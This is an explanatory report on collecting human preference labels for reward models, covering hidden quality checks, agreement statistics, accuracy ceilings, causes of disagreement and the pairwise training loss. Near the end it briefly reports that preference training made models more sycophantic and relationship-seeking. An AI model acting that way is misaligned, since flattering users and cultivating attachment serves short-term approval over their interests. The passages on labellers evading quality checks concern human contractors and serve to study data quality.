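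The team hid pairs with known answers in the regular work, where they made up 5% of each batch. Any labeller who scored below 80% on the hidden pairs, over a window of 50 items, had to stop and retrain. The final dataset has 5,651 pairs with at least three labels each, so each labeller judged about 1,060 pairs and would have seen about 53 hidden ones. If the 50 items are all hidden pairs, the window would fill only near the end of the project. If they are pairs of any kind, the window would contain only two or three hidden pairs, and a single mistake would put a labeller below 80%. The hidden pairs came from the same set as the practice pairs, so labellers may have recognised some of them.

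The team also checked for haste. It expected each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes and flagged any that a labeller finished in under three, though a labeller could avoid the flag by skimming and then leaving the page open. Labellers had to explain each choice in one to three sentences. They could work no more than four hours without a break and judge no more than 30 pairs a day. The lead labeller reviewed a random 2% of finished pairs and every pair marked as low-confidence. The random sample can reveal a common problem but will miss most isolated mistakes.

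Having several people judge each pair protects against individual errors. Suppose careful labellers pick the better response 80% of the time and err independently. A majority of three will be right about 90% of the time, but if one of the three chooses at random, the figure falls to 80%. A vote cannot correct an error that most labellers share, such as preferring a confident answer that happens to be false. Using three labellers also triples the cost, and to save money OpenAI had only one person label most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

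### Labellers who use AI or mislabel on purpose

These checks work less well against people who want to get around them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media on 22 September that some of OpenAI's contractors had been fired for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which showed that a project can include more than ten thousand people. Some contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses, including in real users' conversations. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time", and that this was almost the only offence that got people dismissed quickly. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked through Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts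 forbid using language models for the work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts don't show how common the practice is.

Other contractors look for AI use by reviewing finished work. One of the documents tells them not to use detection tools such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. They are meant to judge the overall pattern and never tell the worker what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This also leaves a wrongly suspected worker with little to respond to.

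Most of these signs appear only in writing. A labeller who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and then clicks the one it picks leaves no repeated words or odd punctuation, and can wait before clicking to avoid looking too fast. Requiring a written reason gives reviewers something to examine, though a labeller can reword the chatbot's reason. Monitoring software of the kind Katya accepted might detect a chatbot open on the same computer, but probably not one on a phone.

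Labellers who copy a chatbot's rankings could raise scores on agreement checks. If the chatbot's rankings usually match the researchers', these labellers will pass the hidden pairs, and if several of them copy the same chatbot, they will agree with each other more than independent people would. The reward model would then learn the chatbot's preferences, including any consistent mistakes, even though the developer was paying for human judgement.

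A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox about deliberately sabotaging the ratings, sometimes by choosing at random and sometimes by picking the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. The effect depends on how many people judge each pair. If a pair has only one label, the wrong choice goes into the training data. With two of the same careful labellers as before and one person who always picks the worse response, the majority is still right 64% of the time.

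A labeller who always picked the worst response would fail almost every hidden pair and be easy to find. Occasional sabotage is much harder to detect, because the threshold must allow for honest mistakes. A labeller who normally matches 90% of the known answers could reverse one choice in ten and still match 82%, just above the 80% that the 2026 team required.

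## How far labellers agree, and the limit this sets on a reward model

Hidden pairs test whether a labeller chooses as the researchers would. A team can also check whether labellers agree with each other, and whether a labeller makes the same choice when repeating an earlier comparison. These three agreement rates can fall for different reasons. Labellers who disagree with the researchers may have misread the guidelines or may want something else from an assistant. Two labellers may disagree because one was careless or because their tastes differ, but a difference in taste cannot explain why someone contradicts their own choice from three days earlier.

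All three also affect how well a reward model can do, because no model can reliably predict choices that people make inconsistently.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who pick at random between two responses still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when labellers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If both answers are equally likely, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 72.6% gives (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45.

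Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often people give each answer. In *PairPref* (2026), which tests when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Yet kappa was 0, because someone who accepts everything would agree that often with anyone who rejects only one pair in 200. When they judged whether a preference applied to a situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time, but kappa was 0.985 because "yes" and "no" were about equally common. Comparisons shown in random order also split about evenly, so for them kappa adds little to the raw agreement rate.

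When a dataset records degrees of preference, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Two labellers lower the score far more when each calls a different response "much better" than when each calls a different response "slightly better".

### What teams have measured

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate, unscreened group agreed more often, at 77.3%. Higher agreement can also come from easier pairs or shared habits, so it doesn't show that the second group labelled better.

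Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by the same supervised model. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, a difference within the margins of error. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can reveal an error that one person missed, but it can also make people conform.

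The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers came from about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

Some later papers report higher agreement. For *TaP* (2025), three PhD students compared 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts and agreed on nearly 80% of them. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also reports about 80% agreement among people who used a rubric to compare answers to legal questions. That figure comes from about 67 pairs, 5% of the 1,331 in total, so its margin of error is roughly ten points either way.

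There is much less evidence on whether people agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response after three days in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones. The 68.0% figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and a change to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. Even so, the result is striking because people were judging answers to their own ChatGPT queries and, unlike InstructGPT's labellers, did not have to guess what the user wanted.

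*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether labellers always have a stable preference to measure. The usual method assumes that each person has a preference about a response, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. Critics have mostly challenged the last assumption. The paper argues that the first two also hold only to varying degrees, and that researchers lack tools to tell how far they hold for a given label. Repeating a small share of comparisons would at least reveal the most unstable ones.

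### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The difficulty of the pairs alone can change the agreement rate by almost as much as the gap between the PhD students and Anthropic's workers, so these figures don't show that the students were more careful. Researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from one policy, and about 80% on the easiest, between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one. Labellers agreed with researchers 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the labeller as well as the pair.

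Comparisons can also become harder during a project. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when both responses had high scores, partly because good responses may be harder to tell apart. Agreement among labellers could therefore fall as the policy improves, even if they work just as carefully.

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and chose opposite ideas 10% of the time. The agreement rate is 44% if a tie counts as agreement only with another tie, and 90% if it counts as agreement with any answer. Excluding every comparison that either person called a tie gives at most 81%.

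Some teams also remove disagreements before they calculate agreement. For the preferences Wang and colleagues collected, weighted kappa was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890 after similar filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268, without such filtering, for MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair.

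Keeping only the labels closest to each other can create agreement where none existed. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will always match, so keeping the closest three labels produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale that Wang and colleagues used, but a kappa calculated after filtering still depends on the filter as well as the labellers.

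Averages over many people can also be very stable when individual choices are not. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two positions they preferred for an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The team repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the average preference for each position from each half. The two estimates matched at 0.975 when the advertisement was labelled as sponsored and 0.966 when it was not, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet the best model predicted only 50.5% and 55.8% of individual answers correctly in the two cases, across six questions that each allowed a tie. Ai and colleagues warn that the reliability figures are not a ceiling on human performance.

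### The ceiling on accuracy

Under some simple assumptions, an agreement rate does put limits on a reward model's accuracy. Suppose that a randomly chosen labeller prefers A to B with probability p. Two labellers both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². Over a whole set of pairs:

Agreement = average of p² + (1 − p)²

For each pair, the best a reward model can do is pick the response that most labellers prefer. It then matches a random labeller with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger:

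Highest possible accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

The same agreement rate can set different ceilings on a reward model's accuracy, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If they were unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54.8%, they would agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones, which makes 72.6%. A perfect reward model would also be 72.6% accurate, because it would get all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones right.

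Alternatively, every pair might be equally contested, with 83.6% of labellers preferring one response. Agreement would again be 0.836² + 0.164², or 72.6%, but a perfect reward model would match a labeller's choice 83.6% of the time. Every other pattern gives a ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. In terms of kappa, the lowest ceiling is (1 + κ)/2 and the highest is (1 + √κ)/2.

| Comparisons | Agreement | Kappa | Ceiling if some pairs are unanimous and the rest evenly split | Ceiling if all pairs are equally contested |
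|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 66.9% | 0.34 | 66.9% | 79.1% |
| InstructGPT, training labellers (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 0.45 | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| InstructGPT, separate group (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 0.55 | 77.3% | 86.9% |

The calculation assumes that labellers come from one pool, choose independently and never give ties. InstructGPT's labellers could give two responses the same rank, so the ceilings calculated for it are approximate. The calculation also assumes that the reward model gives a response the same score regardless of who is judging. If half of the labellers always preferred short answers and half always preferred long ones, such a model could do no better than chance, but a model given each labeller's identity could predict every choice. If individual labellers chose less consistently, that model's accuracy would be limited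 too.

A reward model can also agree with a labeller more often than a second labeller does, without having better judgement than people. The second labeller sometimes makes an unusual choice, whereas a perfect reward model always picks the more popular response. This may be why Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) similarly argues that two examiners generally agree with each other less than the best possible program would agree with their average mark, and that the gap grows as the examiners become less consistent.

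On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched labellers 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labellers matched each other. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the model was close to the best possible rate or up to 12 or 13 points below it.

Ceilings can also be wrong because of how researchers calculate them. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, has five people judge each pair and reports that one person matches the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. But its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each person's own vote helps determine the majority. Five people flipping coins would score 68.75%. If the five chose independently, a score of 74.1% implies that any two of them agreed on only 57–59% of pairs.

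*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting each item's labellers into two groups. One group's labels set the ceiling and the other's test the model. If a model still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test labels or a ceiling set too low, rather than of superhuman performance.

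### Predicting people the model has not learned from

A reward model has to predict the preferences of people who did not label its training data. InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 points less accurate on labellers they had not trained on, a small drop but larger than the margins of error. On the labellers they had trained on, they were 72.4% accurate, and the highest accuracy they could have reached depends on how disagreement was distributed. If labellers disagreed mainly on pairs that split them evenly, the ceiling was as low as 72.6% and the models had little room to improve, but if disagreement was spread evenly across pairs, they could have gained up to 11 points.

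The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had a harder task, because participants judged answers based on their own memories and queries. It was trained on some participants' judgements and predicted the strong preferences of others with 72.8% accuracy, almost matching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. That rate would probably have been higher if people had not been able to switch to "about the same".

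A model can predict labellers' answers well on average but still predict some people's answers poorly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studies models that predict each labeller's answers separately. The models made larger errors for labellers who disagreed more with others in the same dataset. The paper found no significant evidence that models did better on people who had labelled more items. Collecting more labels from people with unusual preferences may therefore not be enough to predict their answers well.

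### More labels per pair or more pairs

A team with a fixed budget can have three people label the same pair of responses or have each label a different pair. For training, more pairs usually look like the better choice. Suppose one response in each pair is better and labellers independently pick it 80% of the time. One label then carries about 0.28 bits of information about which response is better, so one label on each of three pairs gives 0.83 bits in total. Three labels on one pair give 0.59 bits, or 0.52 if the team keeps only the majority choice. Using more pairs also trains the reward model on more prompts and responses.

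Stiennon and colleagues had evidence on both collecting more labels per comparison and collecting more comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so tripling it would add about 1.7. These gains are not directly comparable, because the first is in the quality of the labels and the second is in the quality of the model. A reward model can average out random errors across many similar pairs even when each pair has one label. The team used one label for most comparisons so that it could collect more of them. Removing labels given with low confidence made the reward model worse, and leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help.

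Repeated labels are more useful for finding out how good a reward model could be. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only comparisons with at least two labels because its method depends on the share of people who prefer each response. A single label doesn't show whether everyone agrees on a pair or people are evenly split.

Two or three labels per pair are still not enough to determine the limit on a reward model's accuracy. With two possible answers, the rate at which three labellers all agree follows directly from the rate at which two agree. If two labellers agree on 72.6% of pairs, three will all agree on 58.9%, whether disagreement is concentrated on a few pairs or spread evenly.

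*TripScore* (2025) had people judge travel plans by choosing among three answers, and two people agreed 71.7% of the time. Assuming that every comparison was equally hard, the paper calculated that a typical person gives the underlying correct answer 83.9% of the time. As a check, it used the same assumption to predict how often three people would all agree. The prediction was about 59.2%, and the observed rate was 59.0%. But if people were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split between two answers on the rest, the predicted rate would be 57.5%, which is not far off. The check therefore provides only weak support for the higher ceiling of 83.9%.

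Four labels per pair, on a few hundred pairs, would be enough to tell whether InstructGPT's pairs were all equally contested or whether labellers were unanimous on some and evenly divided on the rest. Four labellers would split two against two on about 11% of pairs in the first case and about 21% in the second. Estimating p for a particular pair takes many more labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Even with ten labels, the observed share for an evenly split pair will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

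Repeated labels also make a better test set, but only on pairs where most labellers would prefer the same response. Suppose a team tests a perfect reward model against the majority of five labels instead of a single label. If all pairs are equally contested, measured accuracy rises from 83.6% to 96.6%. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it stays at 72.6%, because the majority on an evenly split pair is random.

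A team can collect more labels for some comparisons than for others. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to one person, but took 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement and show labellers where they had disagreed.

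## What disagreement means and how it is handled

An agreement rate shows how often labellers disagree, but not why. What the team should do depends on the cause. It can retrain a careless labeller or rewrite a vague instruction, but neither will resolve a difference in values.

### Six reasons for disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, traces disagreement to the material, the task or the labeller. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict. Disagreement over model responses has six causes worth distinguishing.

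The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot responses. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person in that data who twice rated a response that merely repeated the user's question, scoring it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The person probably hadn't read the response when they gave it 47.

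Labellers may also disagree because the responses are about equally good. Few people have a reason to prefer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but they have to choose one if the form has no option for a tie.

Some prompts are ambiguous. In an example from *Diverging Preferences*, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed the PostgreSQL command prompt and asked what to do next. Questions of fact can be ambiguous too. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can mean 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5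 sometimes favoured code that runs faster in the average case, while experts may have been thinking of the worst case.

Labellers can understand the prompt and still interpret the labelling question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third giving steps to follow. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found the same problem in what PRISM's participants wrote about the AI they wanted. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some participants meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

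Labellers may also agree on what the responses are like but value different qualities. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people found one response warmer and the other more direct, yet three preferred the warmer one and four the more direct one. The warmer response was cut off, which may have lost it votes. Other disagreements are moral, such as whether a model should ever suggest ways to physically discipline a pet.

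Finally, a labeller may have no preference. One PRISM participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Repeated comparisons can separate instability within a person from differences between people. Suppose one person chooses response A with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, independently each time. Then:

Chance that they disagree = average chance that each contradicts themselves + (p₁ − p₂)²

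Two people who each choose A 80% of the time disagree 32% of the time, as often as each would contradict their own earlier choice. If one chooses A 90% of the time and the other 20%, they disagree 74% of the time, and 49 of those 74 points come from the difference between them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar split for the variance of ratings. But even a stable difference may come from different values or from different readings of "helpful", and a team would have to interview labellers or run other tests to find out which.

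### Taste, unclear tasks and mistakes

*Diverging Preferences* examined pairs on which labellers favoured different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, two public datasets. The researchers read a sample from each and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
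|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

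The paper attributes most disagreement to individual taste rather than labellers' mistakes. It estimates that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreement.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without knowing what the labellers had been thinking. Responses often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one, so a difference in length does not show that length caused the split. Without repeated comparisons, the researchers also could not tell lasting tastes from passing ones. They agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

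It is also hard to show that particular groups want different things. In MultiPref, two ordinary labellers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which both labellers agreed and both experts agreed, and found that the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Chance alone could produce this, because if each of the four independently had about an 82% chance of picking the same response and never called a tie, the groups would pick opposite winners on about 9% of such pairs.

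### Whether labels are preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels do not record a preference in the first place. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. They sort labels into four categories and suggest a treatment for each:

1. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. Teams should exclude it or give it less weight.
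2. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. One participant gave the same neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps finding it balanced once and evasive the other time. Teams should improve the question and interpret the answers with caution.
3. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a labeller who did not read the response. Teams should fix the task or screen the labellers.
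4. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if it is not fully settled. Teams should train on it, and if people differ, represent their differences.

The paper proposes four consistency tests to tell these apart. They check whether a person gives similar answers at different times, under different wordings, with the responses in a different order, and on related questions. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. Someone who always reads "helpful" in an unusual way would pass all four tests.

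In PRISM, the team found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The team classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but it had defined a non-attitude partly by whether anyone could plausibly care about the content.

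PRISM's design could also explain some of the changes. Participants rated up to four responses together in the first turn of a conversation and two in later turns (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). The same greeting could therefore score high beside weak replies and lower beside better ones, even if what the person wanted had not changed.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), covers prompts rather than responses. In it, 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For one pair, about security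 research, 22% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost identical, so neither wording made the request seem more harmful overall.

### The 18.6% figure

Filtering out the less consistent half of labellers changed the majority harm judgement on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%). The researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. They compared draws from all labellers with draws from each half. Using only the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent labellers flipped 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure appears to add the changes from both halves (28 of 150).

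Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. Keeping only the less consistent half of the annotators flipped 7.3% of the verdicts, so some of the change may come from using fewer people. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily.

The way the team measured inconsistency is also a problem. It compared how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings, instead of using repeated ratings. Suppose one labeller rates every prompt about child safety 90 and every prompt about finance 10, while another rates mild prompts 10 and severe ones 90 on both themes. This measure would class only the first as perfectly consistent, though the second may have read more carefully. This could help explain why the half classed as consistent rated prompts 13 points more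 harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistent labellers are too permissive.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to predict individual people's ratings in the same data. When given 100 of a person's own ratings as examples, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when the examples were group averages. The ratings therefore reflect something stable about each person, though part of it may be a habit of using the high or low end of the scale.

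### From ratings to side-by-side choices

Unstable ratings do not always mean unstable comparisons. A person whose score for a response falls from 87 to 54 would still choose it over another response they always score at 40. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences. They are more concerned about questions of value, where people may not have made up their minds.

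In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between side-by-side responses and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice the swap on 91% of these trials. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

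This casts doubt on using written reasons to check labels, but it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page no longer showed the two responses together, and participants had little reason to suspect a trick. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they had not reported the swap.

Asking people to make the same choice again gives better evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices only 68.0% of the time, but a real preference can be weak, as Ghafouri and colleagues discuss. In their example, someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. This preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model, yet the person would contradict an earlier choice 37.5% of the time.

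If changes to "about the same" count as reversals, the 68.0% is consistent with people choosing their favourite 80% of the time on every comparison. It is also consistent with people having firm preferences on 36% of comparisons and choosing at random on the rest.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that choices can vary for reasons other than weak preferences. Some people have no preference, and others respond to things the model should not learn. A labeller who always picks the first response will choose A 75% of the time if A comes first 75% of the time. Random ordering cancels the effect of this habit, but not the effect of a habit of picking the longer response. Random labels can also be harmful. When Wu reversed half of the labels at random, the correlation between the reward model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

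The evidence that many harm ratings are unstable applies only partly to comparisons. Some comparisons are clearly unstable too, but the 18.6% figure does not measure how many, or how much removing them would improve a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave that last question open.

### What each remedy loses

Majority vote is the usual way to combine several labels, but it discards the size of the majority. If 60% of labellers favour A, the majority of five labels favours A 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so 85% of the time. Collecting more votes therefore makes a mild preference look strong. With an even number of labels, the result also depends on how the team breaks ties. Jha found that experts and ordinary labellers picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of MultiPref pairs, depending on the rule used.

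A reward model trained on majority labels can score two responses almost as far apart when labellers disagree about them as when they agree. *Diverging Preferences* trained one to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when labellers agreed, and by 1.34 when labellers strongly preferred opposite responses. A policy trained on such scores would learn to produce the responses that one side prefers.

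A vote for the best response also doesn't record whether the others were acceptable. Chua and colleagues had Malaysians judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two people each accepted more than one response. However, participants accepted 65% of responses overall, and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80%. The result therefore shows that people were easy to satisfy, but not that they held distinct cultural views. Their written reasons are better evidence of that. A reward model need not discard every response that loses the vote, because it can give a high score to a close second.

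Dropping contested pairs leaves cleaner data but less of it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only clear preferences for its reward model, which left 291 of 821 judgements. The reward model will still have to score policy responses like those in the dropped pairs, without having trained on those pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops pairs more selectively. It treats a label as an error if the chosen response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, and keeps disagreements about how good each response is. But Bansal and colleagues found that when one group rated responses and another chose between them, the ratings and choices favoured opposite responses on 14% of pairs, so some of these apparent errors may be real disagreements.

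Ghafouri and colleagues suggest keeping all the data but multiplying each labeller's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score, based on how consistently they answer repeated items. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even after 20, a labeller with a true consistency of 70% could easily score 60% or 80%. Weighting also gives more influence to people who apply a crude rule every time, such as choosing the longer response, and less to those who judge harder material. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers who agreed least did not improve their reward model.

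A team can instead train on the distribution of votes, such as a 60–40 split. However, this does not teach an ordinary reward model to recognise contested pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, training on every label lowered a Bradley–Terry model's average confidence from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed on, but the gap between the two responses' scores still identified contested pairs no better than guessing.

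The paper's alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response, then uses them to estimate how many labellers will strongly prefer one response, slightly prefer one, or rate the two as tied. Training brings these estimates closer to the actual votes. Accuracy barely changed, but given one strongly contested MultiPref pair and one other pair, the model identified the contested pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends this approach.

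Vote shares also don't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement, since either can produce an even split. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that agreement is often a noisy and confounded guide to the strength of a preference. Even with a perfect estimate of the split, the developer must still decide what the policy should do about it.

Separate models for groups or individuals avoid averaging everyone's preferences together, but they need enough data from each group or person. Demographic and psychological traits are a weak substitute for that data. In Li and colleagues' study, these traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings. A personal model may also learn someone's passing moods or misreadings as if they were lasting preferences.

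The gain from personalising can be small. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to try several models without knowing which they were using. One model had been trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and another had also learned a separate representation of each participant. People preferred both to the original model, but the personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one. The two-year gap may have hidden some of the benefit, since tastes can change. Training on preferences also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, traits that participants rewarded in short conversations but may harm them over time.

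## Turning a ranking into training data for the reward model

Once a team has decided which labels to keep, it trains the reward model on them. Training aims to lower the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's scores fit the labellers' choices. Each training step computes the gradient, which measures how each of the model's parameters affects the loss, then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

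### The pairwise loss

The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other response and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts the difference between the two scores into the model's predicted probability that the labeller prefers y_w. The loss is 0.693 when that probability is 50%, 0.105 when it is 90% and 2.303 when it is 10%, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

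For a ranking, InstructGPT's loss is the average over the pairs that the ranking contains. Suppose a labeller puts response A first and B second, with C and D tied for last, and the reward model currently scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Four responses make six pairs, but C and D have no winner, so five pairs remain:

| Preferred response | Other response | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss |
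|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| A | C | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |
| A | D | 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.079 |
| B | C | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.474 |
| B | D | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |

The mean loss is 0.254. The model already ranks every pair correctly, but the next training step will still change the scores. Each pair pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down by one minus the predicted probability. The push is 0.378 for B over C, the pair with the lowest predicted probability, and only 0.076 for A over D. Averaged over the five pairs, the net push is +0.105 for A, +0.058 for B, −0.112 for C and −0.052 for D. C falls about twice as fast as D, so the scores of these two tied responses move closer together even though the pair C and D has no effect on the loss.

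Because the same parameters produce every score, an update that lowers C's score also lowers the scores of responses that the model represents similarly. This is how the reward model learns to score text that no labeller has seen.

Disagreement between labels keeps the gap between two responses' scores from growing indefinitely. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.0 higher than B's. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and a model trained on the pair for long enough becomes far too confident about it.

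### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. When the team split these rankings into pairs and shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training pairs that did not carry over to new ones.

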